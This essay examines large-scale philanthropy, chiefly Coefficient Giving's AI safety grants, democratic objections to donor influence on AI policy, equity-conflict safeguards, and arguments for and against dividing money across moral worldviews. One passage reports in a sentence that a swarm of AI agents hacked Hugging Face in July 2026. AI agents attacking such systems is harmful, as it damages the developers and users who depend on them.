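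Better rules on conflicts of interest protect the funder's judgement but give the public no part in the decision. Reich calls large foundations plutocratic but thinks they can still serve democracy. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) excerpts an essay in which he gives two reasons. His pluralism argument is that foundations can pay for public goods that the government neglects. His discovery argument is that they can take risks over a longer period than businesses or elected officials usually can.

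The discovery argument, as Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* explains it, is that foundations can experiment because they answer to nobody, which is the usual complaint against them. A mayor who funds a 15-year trial may lose office before it ends, while a foundation can wait. Reich's examples include America's 911 emergency number and Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. According to Nee, in *Whither Big Philanthropy*, both began as experiments funded by philanthropists, and the government later expanded them nationwide. Elected officials therefore decided whether everybody should have these programs, after donors had taken the risk that they would fail.

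Open Philanthropy's early AI grants fit this pattern. In 2015 few voters or companies were asking for research on how to control advanced AI, and no government had to use what the researchers found. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped start, is a more recent example. It received a $36 million grant in November 2025. In July 2026, after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy.

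### Private power over public matters

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, is less willing to excuse private power on the grounds that it produces good results. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), she argues that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even if they mean well and have no dealings with politicians. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes her view that it is "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control matters of common concern. The word "presumptively" allows exceptions, but donors have to justify them.

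She also worries separately about paternalism. In the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), she explains that donors may expect the people they help to defer to the donors' ideas of what is good for them. Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), which Saunders-Hastings called a major contribution to the subject in her review, puts more weight on collective decisions. Lechterman argues that citizens should together settle the terms of their common life, and that they lose something when a donor settles those terms for them, even if the donor chooses well.

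Reich himself later joined Saunders-Hastings in asking donors to share control. Their *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* discusses an HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but child mortality and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. Botswana's elected officials also complained that the foundation had left them out of its decisions.

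The two philosophers think the Gates Foundation probably does far more good than harm, but they argue that a donor who claims to act in other people's interests should give those people some influence over how it is done. They don't think donors must consult everyone before choosing a cause.

Resolution raises a similar question about staff. Some founders of that $160 million project came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government that voters can remove. They may do better work outside it, and might have left anyway. But Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. A funder that pays for attractive jobs elsewhere may worsen that problem even as it tries to solve it.

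Consulting the people affected is much harder in AI safety than in Botswana, because the work is supposed to protect everyone, including people not yet born. A funder couldn't ask all of them about a research grant, but it could ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens about a particular proposal, such as requiring companies to get a licence before training the largest models.

### Grants that aim to change the law

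The discovery argument is weaker for grants that aim to influence policy. When a donor pays for an experiment, officials are left to judge the result, but a donor who pays for advocacy is trying to influence that judgement. Failure also does more harm in policy, because a bad law harms everyone, while a failed experiment mostly wastes the donor's money.

Suppose a $5 million campaign raises the chance of a new AI law from 20% to 30%. If the law is a mistake that costs the public $2 billion, the campaign's expected cost to the public is $200 million, or 40 times what the donor spent. The expected benefit would be just as large if the law prevented $2 billion of harm. But in either case, the donor would decide whether the public takes the risk.

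Lawmakers still make the final decisions, and AI companies lobby them too. If those companies underinvest in safety, as Coefficient Giving expects, donors can counter their lobbying. This is a good reason to prefer a debate that includes philanthropic money to one that companies dominate, although a contest between companies and billionaires is still not public control. Donors can also influence which issues lawmakers discuss. HistPhil's *Political Scientists and Philanthropy* (2017) describes this power over the public agenda as one of the main democratic objections to elite philanthropy.

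Open Philanthropy has faced that objection over AI. Politico reported in October 2023 that it was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the story feared that this network would lead lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of the harm AI was already doing, and that the resulting rules would favour the leading AI companies. Other critics, in the AI industry, believe safety fears are overstated, and Smith writes that Coefficient Giving's association with effective altruism has made it a target for them.

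Berger answers that philanthropy has a natural role in building safeguards, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He told Smith that donors can fund technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people who acquire it. Governments do need such people, but the critics object to this route because the donor helps decide who gets the training and therefore who is likely to advise the government.

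He also thinks philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but might never win a majority. This reasoning works well for global health, since a donor can buy mosquito nets without asking a majority to do anything, but badly for AI laws, which bind people who disagree with them. If most voters would reject a rule, a donor has reason to hesitate before paying to get it passed. If most voters want the rule and company lobbying is blocking it, the donor has a better defence, but then the cause is a majoritarian one.

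### Explaining and sharing decisions

The simplest remedy is for the funder to publish its reasons. Open Philanthropy set out to do this, but in September 2016 Karnofsky announced that it would no longer write in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still only outlined the argument. He added that in policy work, publishing too much about grantees' plans could help their opponents. In rare cases, Open Philanthropy might even delay publishing a grant's date, amount and recipient.

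Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants became short. A February 2024 EA Forum post, *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants...*, covered the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the 30 had a one-paragraph explanation. Karnofsky's reason for secrecy is strongest in contested policy work, where the public also has the strongest claim to an explanation. A funder could partly satisfy both concerns by publishing its reasoning a year or two after a campaign ended, when opponents would have less to gain from reading it.

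Outside reviewers could read material that the public can't. Reich wants the law to require peer review of foundations, to check that they are experimenting, and to limit how long they can exist. Politeness would be a problem in peer review of AI grants too, because many of the qualified reviewers depend on Coefficient Giving's funding or hope to receive it. A useful panel would need some members who would never want the funder's money, such as retired officials or academics who doubt that AI poses an existential risk.

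Having more donors also helps somewhat, because a donor who dislikes Coefficient Giving's AI work can leave, which gives the staff a reason to explain themselves. But the same staff choose the grants as long as donors stay in the same funds. Separate funders give researchers more independence, because a research group that can apply elsewhere has less to fear from criticising Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists several such funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances.

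Coefficient Giving can also pay other people to make grants, a practice called regranting. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), it offers grants of $200,000 to more than $50 million to new or growing funds in global health and wellbeing, and plans to make at least 13 of them. A similar programme for AI would put more people in charge of decisions, but the new grantmakers would be independent only if they could disagree with Coefficient Giving without losing their budgets. Five- or ten-year grants would protect them better than annual ones.

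### Giving away the equity

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies instead of making grants, because some important work on AI safety and biosecurity happens in businesses. These investments create a new conflict of interest. Suppose Coefficient Giving owns 5% of a $1 billion company that tests AI systems, and also funds advocates of a law requiring such tests. If the law doubled the company's value, its stake would be worth $50 million more.

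In October 2026 Coefficient Giving made it standard practice to give any future equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, the bed-net charity. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds.

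This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure, because it removes the shares instead of just telling people about them. A sceptic could still point out that the money goes to a cause the funder already supports. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $2 billion to GiveWell's malaria grantmaking for 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). If the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) received a $50 million windfall, the two funders could in principle give $50 million less to malaria and spend it on something else, leaving them about as well off as if they had kept the shares. They may not want to do this, and AMF believes it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. A public promise not to cut malaria grants in response would answer the sceptic more fully.

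The policy also does not cover donors' own fortunes. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the money that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI may release. Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But The Next Web observes that the new money originates in the same handful of companies, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets. A donor who still held Anthropic shares would gain from a law that favoured Anthropic, and would not have to give that gain to the Against Malaria Foundation.

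## What a worldview is, and why one tends to take the whole budget

A funder that chooses grants by expected value first has to decide what counts as valuable. Mosquito nets, cage-free campaigns and AI safety research help different beings at different times. Even with better data on all three, the funder couldn't rank them without deciding how much hens and future people matter.

In his December 2016 essay, Karnofsky used "worldview" for the "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that settle such questions. A worldview involves uncertainty about facts, morality and method. Whether hens suffer in cages as a person would is a factual question. Two people who agree about what a hen feels can still disagree morally about how much it matters. They can also disagree about method, such as whether a donor should act on a long calculation built from guesses.

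These are hard to separate in practice. A donor who gives only to malaria charities may doubt that hens feel much, believe that people owe more to each other than to animals, or distrust any calculation that puts a number on a hen's welfare. Research might settle what hens feel, but it can't refute a belief in special obligations to humans. Giving the distrust of calculation a 30% probability and including it in the calculation doesn't help either, because a donor who distrusts the method has no reason to trust the result.

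Open Philanthropy investigated which creatures deserve moral concern and published a long report with probabilities that various species are conscious in a way that matters. But according to its 2018 update on how it chose causes, the report's author was not comfortable publishing even rough guesses at how much each species should count.

### The worldviews of 2018 and today

The 2018 update started from two disagreements: whether animals count, and how far ahead a funder should look. Together they give four combinations. Karnofsky merged the two that look far ahead, because one measure, the odds that civilisation eventually reaches a good and secure state, serves both. That left three:

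- Under the longtermist worldview, a funder judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. This usually means giving real weight to happy people who would otherwise never exist, and being comfortable with speculation about the distant future.
- Under the near-termist, human-centric worldview, a funder counts the good it does for people that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. Animals have no weight.
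- Under the near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview, the period is similar, but most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help count for at least 1% as much as a human.

Karnofsky called these divisions crude, though he thought most people fell on one side or the other of each.

Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews. Global health and wellbeing favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Global catastrophic risk concerns unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm. Scientific and technological progress emphasises discoveries that build on one another, and the animal-inclusive worldview extends moral concern beyond humans. In 2018 Open Philanthropy treated science funding not as a separate worldview but as useful to all of them, for example by attracting good advisers. The catastrophe worldview is now named after a problem instead of a belief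 about the future, so people who care mainly about the present can hold it too.

### Hens and malaria

Karnofsky's 2016 comparison shows how much can depend on one moral judgement. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. A donor can therefore buy 10,000 hen-years for the price of one human year.

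If a hen-year matters as much as a human-year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human counts 100 times as much as a hen, the campaigns still do 100 times as much. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns achieve nothing. The two options are equally good only if a hen has one ten-thousandth of a human's weight, and they are within a factor of two of each other only if the weight is between 1/20,000 and 1/5,000. Karnofsky thought the true weight was unlikely to fall in so narrow a range.

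Both estimates are rough, and he expected the gap to narrow once they were properly corrected for error. That would move the break-even point, but the problem would remain. If the campaigns did a tenth as much good as he thought, a donor should choose them at any weight above 1/1,000 and the nets at any weight below.

A donor who is unsure of the weight will still favor one cause over splitting the budget, at least under the common-metric approach of scoring every grant in one unit. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 example, a donor sees a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as humans and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. Their expected weight is (0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5%. With the 2016 figures, that makes the hen campaigns 50 times as good as the nets, even though the donor sees a 50% chance that the campaigns are worthless. The donor would have to be 99% sure that chickens count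 for nothing before the nets were equally good.

### The long-term future

The case for giving one worldview the whole budget gets even stronger when future generations count. In 2018 Karnofsky said there was a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that he would come to think preventing extinction was at least a trillion times more valuable than the lives saved today would suggest, because of all the people who could live later.

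Suppose $1 million spent on nets saves 200 lives, and the same sum spent on preventing catastrophes lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 billion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the second grant saves 0.08 lives on average, far fewer than the nets. But if preventing extinction is a trillion times as valuable as saving those 8 billion people, the grant is worth 80 billion lives. A donor who gives this view a 10% chance of being right would value the grant at 8 billion lives, which is 40 million times as much as the nets. The two would be equal only if that chance fell to one in 400 million. The hen campaigns, at 50 times the value of the nets, would also be worth far less than the grant.

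Some people accept this reasoning even if the arguments for focusing on the far future are more than 99% likely to be misguided. Karnofsky observed that this leaves them no realistic possibility of changing their minds. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance that a common metric would lead it to go "all-in" on something very close to longtermism.

Greaves and Ord describe a more general version of this pattern in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They consider a person who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. On the Total View, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a larger happy population is better. On the Average View, only average wellbeing matters. If the person averages the theories' verdicts, weighting each by its probability, the result comes to match the Total View or a closely related view as the number of lives at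 stake grows, no matter how improbable the person thinks the Total View is. One of their cases is a policy that makes existing people better off but raises the risk of extinction. Their rough calculations suggested that real populations could well be large enough for this to happen, and they had some sympathy with readers who would therefore reject the averaging.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that for any sure benefit, however large, and any chance, however small, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Many people feel that something has gone wrong when such a tiny chance decides everything. The case for Karnofsky's grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths does not depend on fanaticism, because 10% is not tiny. The case for a grant with a one in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction comes much closer to depending on it.

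*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the number of years on the ticket is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

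There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable. Someone who accepts every swap is what they call reckless, which is almost exactly what others call fanatical. Someone who stops accepting swaps at some point is timid, because they refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Anyone else has to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

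Timidity sounds like common sense, and its most natural defence is that value has an upper limit. If it does, helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could have trivial value because life had gone wonderfully in a remote galaxy long ago. Recklessness also has absurd implications, since a reckless person would give up any finite benefit for the slightest chance of an infinite one, and could spend a civilisation's wealth on research that was almost certain to fail.

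Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks people should accept the fanatical conclusion. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bed nets or fund physics research that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He concludes that the research is the better choice. He gives little weight to the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

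He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger results than accepting it, writing that "the cure is worse than the disease". A donor who rejects it must sometimes let a choice between two charities depend on beliefs about how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. Wilkinson later defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from two other philosophers. The argument is a serious objection to simple ways of ignoring small chances, but a donor could reasonably find it easier to accept this dependence on ancient Egypt than to give up a certain rescue for a tiny chance of a much larger benefit.

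A donor who doubts fanaticism may still be committed to it. Suppose the donor treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility, and always prefers one option to another if some plausible moral theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the donor's overall scale of value must then be a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however little weight that theory gets, so the donor still has to take the long shots.

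One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Greaves and Ord object that a person with only 10% confidence in their favourite theory might then choose something they are 90% sure is much worse. Following it would not divide a budget either, since a funder with 40%, 35% and 25% confidence in the three worldviews of 2018 would give everything to the first.

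### The choice of unit

All these calculations assume that the worldviews measure value on the same scale. In 2018 Open Philanthropy described two ways to set that scale, which give opposite results. A funder can fix the value of improving a human's life and estimate the value of improving a chicken's life relative to it, or start with the chicken and estimate the human's relative value.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a human counts as much as 100 chickens, and a 50% chance that a human counts as much as a billion. If the human is worth 1, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or a billionth, which averages about 0.005. If the chicken is worth 1, a human is worth either 100 or a billion, which averages about 500 million. Applied to the 2016 prices, where one human year costs as much as 10,000 hen-years, the two methods give these results:

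| Fixed unit | Average exchange rate | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| A year of human life | 1 human = about 200 chickens | Hen campaigns, by 50 to 1 |
| A year of chicken life | 1 human = about 500 million chickens | Malaria nets, by 50,000 to 1 |

Both rows use the same probabilities and moral views. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the human unit, because the animal-inclusive view seems to imply that more is at stake in the world, but he had no clear principle for choosing.

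This is a version of the two-envelope problem. A person holds one of two envelopes and knows that one contains twice as much money as the other. If theirs contains X, the other seems equally likely to contain half of X or twice X, which averages 1.25X, so they should swap. After swapping, the same argument implies that they should swap back. The mistake is that X stands for a different sum in each case. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, X is $10 when the other envelope contains twice as much, and $20 when it contains half as much. The person gains $10 by swapping in the first case and loses $10 in the second, so on average swapping gains nothing.

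Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. He considers a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. On one theory every animal counts equally, and on the other an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human. Fixing the human's value at 1 gives the two elephants an average combined value of 1.25 across the theories, but fixing the elephants' combined value at 1 gives the human an average value of 1.25.

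Tomasik thinks the puzzle can be solved when the uncertainty is factual, because there is then a single scale, but not when it is moral. Multiplying all of one moral theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what that theory recommends. But doing this to the theory that favours the human changes the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants.

In *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, Derek Shiller defends keeping the human unit fixed. People know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning more about chickens would not change that. So if only pleasure and pain matter, the uncertainty is about the chickens, and the human value should stay fixed. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules, who had been sceptical of such comparisons until about December 2023, also concludes that the problem can be solved for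 animals.

Shiller's argument is convincing for donors who are unsure what hens feel, but less so for donors who think a human life has value beyond its pleasures. The EA Forum post *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only pleasure and pain matter, in which case global health work does 1 unit of good and animal work does 500, and a 50% chance that other things matter too, in which case global health work does 1,000 and animal work does 1. Global health work then averages 500.5 units and animal work 250.5. A small chance that the view favoring animals is right justifies switching to animal work only if the value of helping humans stays about the same in every case.

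The comparison with future generations is even harder to fix. The figure of 40 million above depends on the assumption that saving a person today is worth the same to a longtermist as to someone who cares only about people who already exist. St. Jules found his kind of argument less compelling for that disagreement, because the two sides may base value on fundamentally different things.

### The case for backing one worldview

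A critic of worldview diversification can accept all this and still object to dividing the money. A funder that doesn't know the right unit can choose the most defensible one, as it does with every other difficult judgement, and spend its whole budget according to the worldview that then looks best.

Investors spread their money because a big loss can ruin them, and because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Neither reason applies to a donor trying to help others. A failed grant carries no penalty beyond the wasted money, and the thousandth person saved benefits as much as the first. Karnofsky agreed that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy and said Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral in this sense.

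Caution can also reduce the good a funder expects to do. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and nets do one unit of good per dollar. Spending guided by a rival worldview has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 units per dollar and a 99% chance of doing nothing, for an average of 100. Putting everything into the rival produces 10 billion units on average, while an even split produces 5.05 billion. The funder gives up almost half the expected good to be sure of doing some. That loss falls on the people or animals it could have helped, who don't benefit from the funder's peace of mind.

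Karnofsky conceded that diminishing returns would probably not justify splitting the budget if the gap between worldviews were several orders of magnitude. Coefficient Giving also accepts that dividing its money means it will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

Karnofsky thought dividing money among causes made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. He still favoured dividing Open Philanthropy's money, partly because he thought the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value, all things considered. He found that judgement difficult to model formally, and it is hard to reconcile with his own calculation, in which one cause could be 10,000 times better than another or worth nothing, depending on how much moral weight a hen has.

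## The arguments for dividing money among worldviews

In his first argument for dividing the money, Karnofsky accepts that a funder should do as much good as possible on average. He relies on his rule of thumb that in some causes, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to divide among ten worldviews (the example is Karnofsky's, apart from the dollar amounts). The first $100 million given to the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first $100 million given to any other does 1 unit. Giving the whole $1 billion to the best worldview does 10 units of good, while giving $100 million to each does 5 + 9 = 14. The even split does 40% more good, although nine-tenths of the money goes to worldviews that look much worse.

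If the best worldview is k times as good as each of the others, concentrating the money on it produces 2k units and spreading the money evenly produces k + 9, so concentrating produces more when k is above 9.

Karnofsky did not argue for equal shares, and they aren't the best division here. As an illustration, assume that his rule holds at every level of spending, which is more than he claimed. The good that a worldview's money does is then:

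good = v × m^0.30

The good done under a worldview is v × m^0.30, where m is the money it gets and v is how good the worldview is. The exponent is 0.30 because 10^0.30 is about 2, so ten times the money does about twice the good. The funder does best when the next dollar would do the same amount of good under every worldview, since otherwise it could do more good by moving a dollar from one to another. The good done by the next dollar is proportional to v × m^−0.70, which is equal across worldviews when each one gets money in proportion to v^1.43, where 1.43 is 1/0.70.

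For the worldview that is five times as good, v^1.43 is 10. It therefore gets 10 parts of the budget out of 19, and the total rises from 14 units to 15.7. A bigger lead changes the shares quickly:

| Best worldview compared with each of the others | Its share of $1 billion | Amount for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 53% | $53 million |
| 50 times as good | 97% | $3.6 million |
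| 1,000 times as good | 99.95% | $51,000 |

In the last row, the funder still diversifies in theory, but $51,000 would barely pay for one employee. Diminishing returns therefore support a substantial division of the money only among worldviews of roughly similar value, and the usual estimates are far apart. In those estimates, the hen campaigns are 50 times as good as malaria nets, and the grant against extinction is 40 million times as good.

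Karnofsky thought the chance of mistakes strengthened his case. In a footnote, he supposes that one of the ten worldviews would do 1,000 units of good and another would do none, but nobody knows which ones. The even spread is sure to include the valuable one, so it produces at least 1,008 units. A funder that backs the apparent best has a 10% chance of picking the valuable one, a 10% chance of picking the worthless one and an 80% chance of getting the expected 5. On average, it produces 2 × (100 + 0 + 4) = 208 units.

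Spreading the money wins here because the possible mistakes make the worldviews almost equal in expected value, not because hedging itself is rewarded. Once the funder allows for those mistakes, the apparent best is worth 104 on average and each of the others 100.8. A longtermist would reply that the worldviews do not all have the same chance of enormous value, because most of that value lies in the distant future. If only the apparent best could turn out to be worth 1,000, the others would still be worth 1 each, and concentrating would win by 208 to 113.

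The argument also explains why Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to small donors. A gift of $100,000 hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the donor can give all of it to the best cause. A large funder has to consider everyone else's spending too. On the same assumptions, if other donors raise the total going to AI safety tenfold, the next dollar there does a fifth as much good as before, whoever gives it.

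### A deal made before anyone is rich

Adding up good across worldviews requires a shared unit, and Karnofsky was not sure one existed. His second argument doesn't need one. He imagines that the worldviews belong to different people whose values no amount of learning would reconcile, and asks what they would agree to before they knew how much money each would have. This is a variant of the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", except that Karnofsky's people already know what they value in life.

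People who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that anyone who ends up much richer than the rest will put some money into the causes each of them cares about most, up to the point of diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten people and one of them will get the whole $1 billion. Without a deal, that person does 2 units of good by their own standards and the others do none. With a deal, each person's cause gets $100 million, which does 1 unit of good, half of what the rich person could have done for their own cause alone. But before they know who will get the money, each person has a one in ten chance of doing 2 units, or 0.2 on average, so the deal increases the good each can expect fivefold. They can have reason to accept it even if they aren't averse to risk and don't care about each other's causes, and they don't have to compare a hen's welfare with a human's.

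The deal still depends on diminishing returns. Karnofsky saw little sign of these in giving cash to poor households. Without them, $1 billion in cash transfers would do ten times as much good as $100 million, so a one in ten chance of $1 billion would be worth the same as a certain $100 million. Someone who favors cash transfers would therefore gain nothing on average from the deal.

It also depends on everyone having a similar chance of becoming rich. Suppose one of two people has a 90% chance of getting the fortune. If the whole fortune does 1 unit of good, half of it does about 0.81 under the same rule. The likely winner expects 0.9 without a deal, so would refuse an equal split. Karnofsky's story gives equal shares only if the veil hides these odds as well.

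A harder problem is deciding who takes part. Karnofsky had in mind the worldviews that Open Philanthropy found appealing, but a bargain among people with different values would also include those who would spend the fortune on cathedrals or opera. If the funder leaves them out because it finds their values unconvincing, it is using its own judgement to decide who gets money, and the appeal to fairness applies only to those it has already chosen. Karnofsky added in a footnote that he could imagine extending the idea to animals' value systems.

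The split also depends on how the funder counts worldviews. With equal shares, longtermism would have received half of the money under the four combinations of 2018, but only a third after Karnofsky merged the two longtermist ones. The veil of ignorance argument doesn't determine which count is right.

Karnofsky suggested that the rich party might also agree to give more where its money could make more difference, for instance in neglected areas. That would have favoured work on hens and AI over global health in 2016, and would favour AI less now. But no one made any of these promises. A longtermist may ask why one foundation should honour an imaginary deal when most rich donors, who would also be bound by it, give nothing to protect future generations.

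### Values with no common scale

In 2016 Karnofsky raised the lack of a shared scale mainly as a doubt about his first argument. Coefficient Giving now considers it the "most compelling" reason to diversify and treats diminishing returns as a supporting argument.

In Coefficient Giving's examples, people disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. Some care most about reciprocity and their social bonds with others alive today, while others add up the welfare of every sentient being over millions of years. Some people may think that a utilitarian who treats human and animal suffering alike misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. Coefficient Giving doubts that anyone can convert such views into a single unit such as lives saved today, though it admits that this position is controversial. In practice, it generally bases each worldview's share of the money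 on how credible or well supported it finds that worldview overall.

If Coefficient Giving is right, the case for giving everything to one worldview loses its main support, because the figures of 50 and 40 million can't be calculated without an exchange rate. But this doesn't show that a funder should divide its money. If no scale covers both malaria nets and AI safety, moving $1 million between them in either direction is neither an improvement nor a mistake. An even split, a 90–10 split and giving everything to one side are then equally defensible.

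The funder needs another premise to justify dividing the money. It could treat the worldviews as people with a claim on the same money. Open Philanthropy considered this in 2018 and noted that the obvious fair answer for two such people would be half each. But it called an even split "blunt and unprincipled" and wanted to give more to the worldviews it found more plausible.

Philosophers have only recently tried to justify dividing money among worldviews. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their confidence in different moral theories, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports this. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops an account that might. A person divides their resources among the theories they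 find credible, then spends each share as that theory recommends. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that fixed shares can miss trades that would serve both sides better. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, Michael Plant prefers to imagine the theories bargaining inside one person's head. He thinks this would justify something like worldview diversification, whereas averaging the theories' verdicts leads to longtermism.

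These proposals make the practice coherent, but a moral theory, unlike a person, can't suffer an injustice when it gets no money. If the shares reflect the chance that each theory is true, dividing the money in proportion may even look like a mistake. Someone guessing the colour of cards drawn at random from a pack that is 60% red will be right 60% of the time by always guessing red, but only 52% of the time by guessing red 60% of the time and black 40% of the time. A defender can answer that every correct guess about a card scores the same, while nobody can say how a success for hens compares with one for future people. That is enough to reject the comparison with cards, but it isn't a reason to divide the money in proportion.

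The funder may also be unsure whether a common scale exists. Karnofsky suggested in 2016 that it could assign a probability to there being one. For example, it might see a 50% chance that the worldviews were comparable, in which case longtermism should get everything, and a 50% chance that they weren't, in which case the three worldviews of 2018 should get equal shares. Longtermism would then receive 67% and the other two 17% each. Karnofsky had not worked out a detailed framework of this kind, and Coefficient Giving still claims no precise formula. It says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated. Without a common scale, nobody could show that one worldview offered far more good than the others, so it could dominate only by becoming far more credible.

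### Outlier opportunities

Dividing money by credibility alone ignores how good the available grants are. In 2018 Karnofsky proposed a principle that takes this into account without a full exchange rate between worldviews. If a funder can do an extraordinary amount of good by the standards of one plausible worldview while giving up a modest and ordinary amount of good by the standards of another, it should do so.

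In his example, a funder has $100 million to give. Cage-free reforms improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and GiveWell's top charities improve one year of human life per $500. If the funder values a year of chicken life at 0.5% of a year of human life, the reforms achieve the equivalent of 5 human years per dollar. That makes them 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities, so the reforms get all the money. Then the funder finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, and nobody else will pay for it.

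The treatment provides 2 human years per dollar, which is 1,000 times as much as GiveWell's charities but only 40% as much as the chicken reforms. A funder who compared all grants on a common metric would therefore reject it. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. The grant would use $1 million, or 1% of the budget, and so reduce what could be achieved under the chicken worldview by 1%. Under the human-centred worldview, it would do ten times as much good as giving the other $99 million to GiveWell's charities.

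The loss looks small only as a percentage, since the $1 million would have improved a billion years of chicken life. Helping 99 times as many other hens does nothing for those that stay in cages. Anyone who trusts the 0.5% figure should refuse the treatment. Karnofsky's intuition makes most sense for a funder that doubts the figure, so the principle may add little to the argument about common scales. Open Philanthropy thought some version of the principle might follow from that argument anyway.

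What counts as an outlier is also unclear. Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent on any worldview might often qualify, because it pays for staff, a search for opportunities and the best grants they find. He called this highly debatable. When AI safety had hardly any funders, this would have been a good argument for some early AI grants, even at a foundation devoted to global health. It doesn't support giving a worldview a large permanent share of the money, because once a funder has made the best grants, the remaining ones are not outliers.

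### Practical benefits

The remaining arguments concern the organisation itself. Staff need years to learn a field, and Karnofsky expected his views about the best worldview to change. A funder that already has people in several causes can quickly spend more on whichever one turns out to matter most. AI is the clearest example, because the organisation already had a decade of experience in the field by the time rapid progress persuaded Berger. Grantmakers are now scarcer than money, so that head start probably helped a good deal.

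Working in many causes also makes a funder useful to more donors. Karnofsky hoped that Open Philanthropy would become the leading source of advice on effective giving. If a common metric had led it to fund only animal welfare, that ambition would have depended on a handful of very small fields. He also thought that staff could learn what a new field might eventually need by working in well-established fields with many organisations. He mentioned morale and recruiting too, but did not think these could justify diversification on their own.

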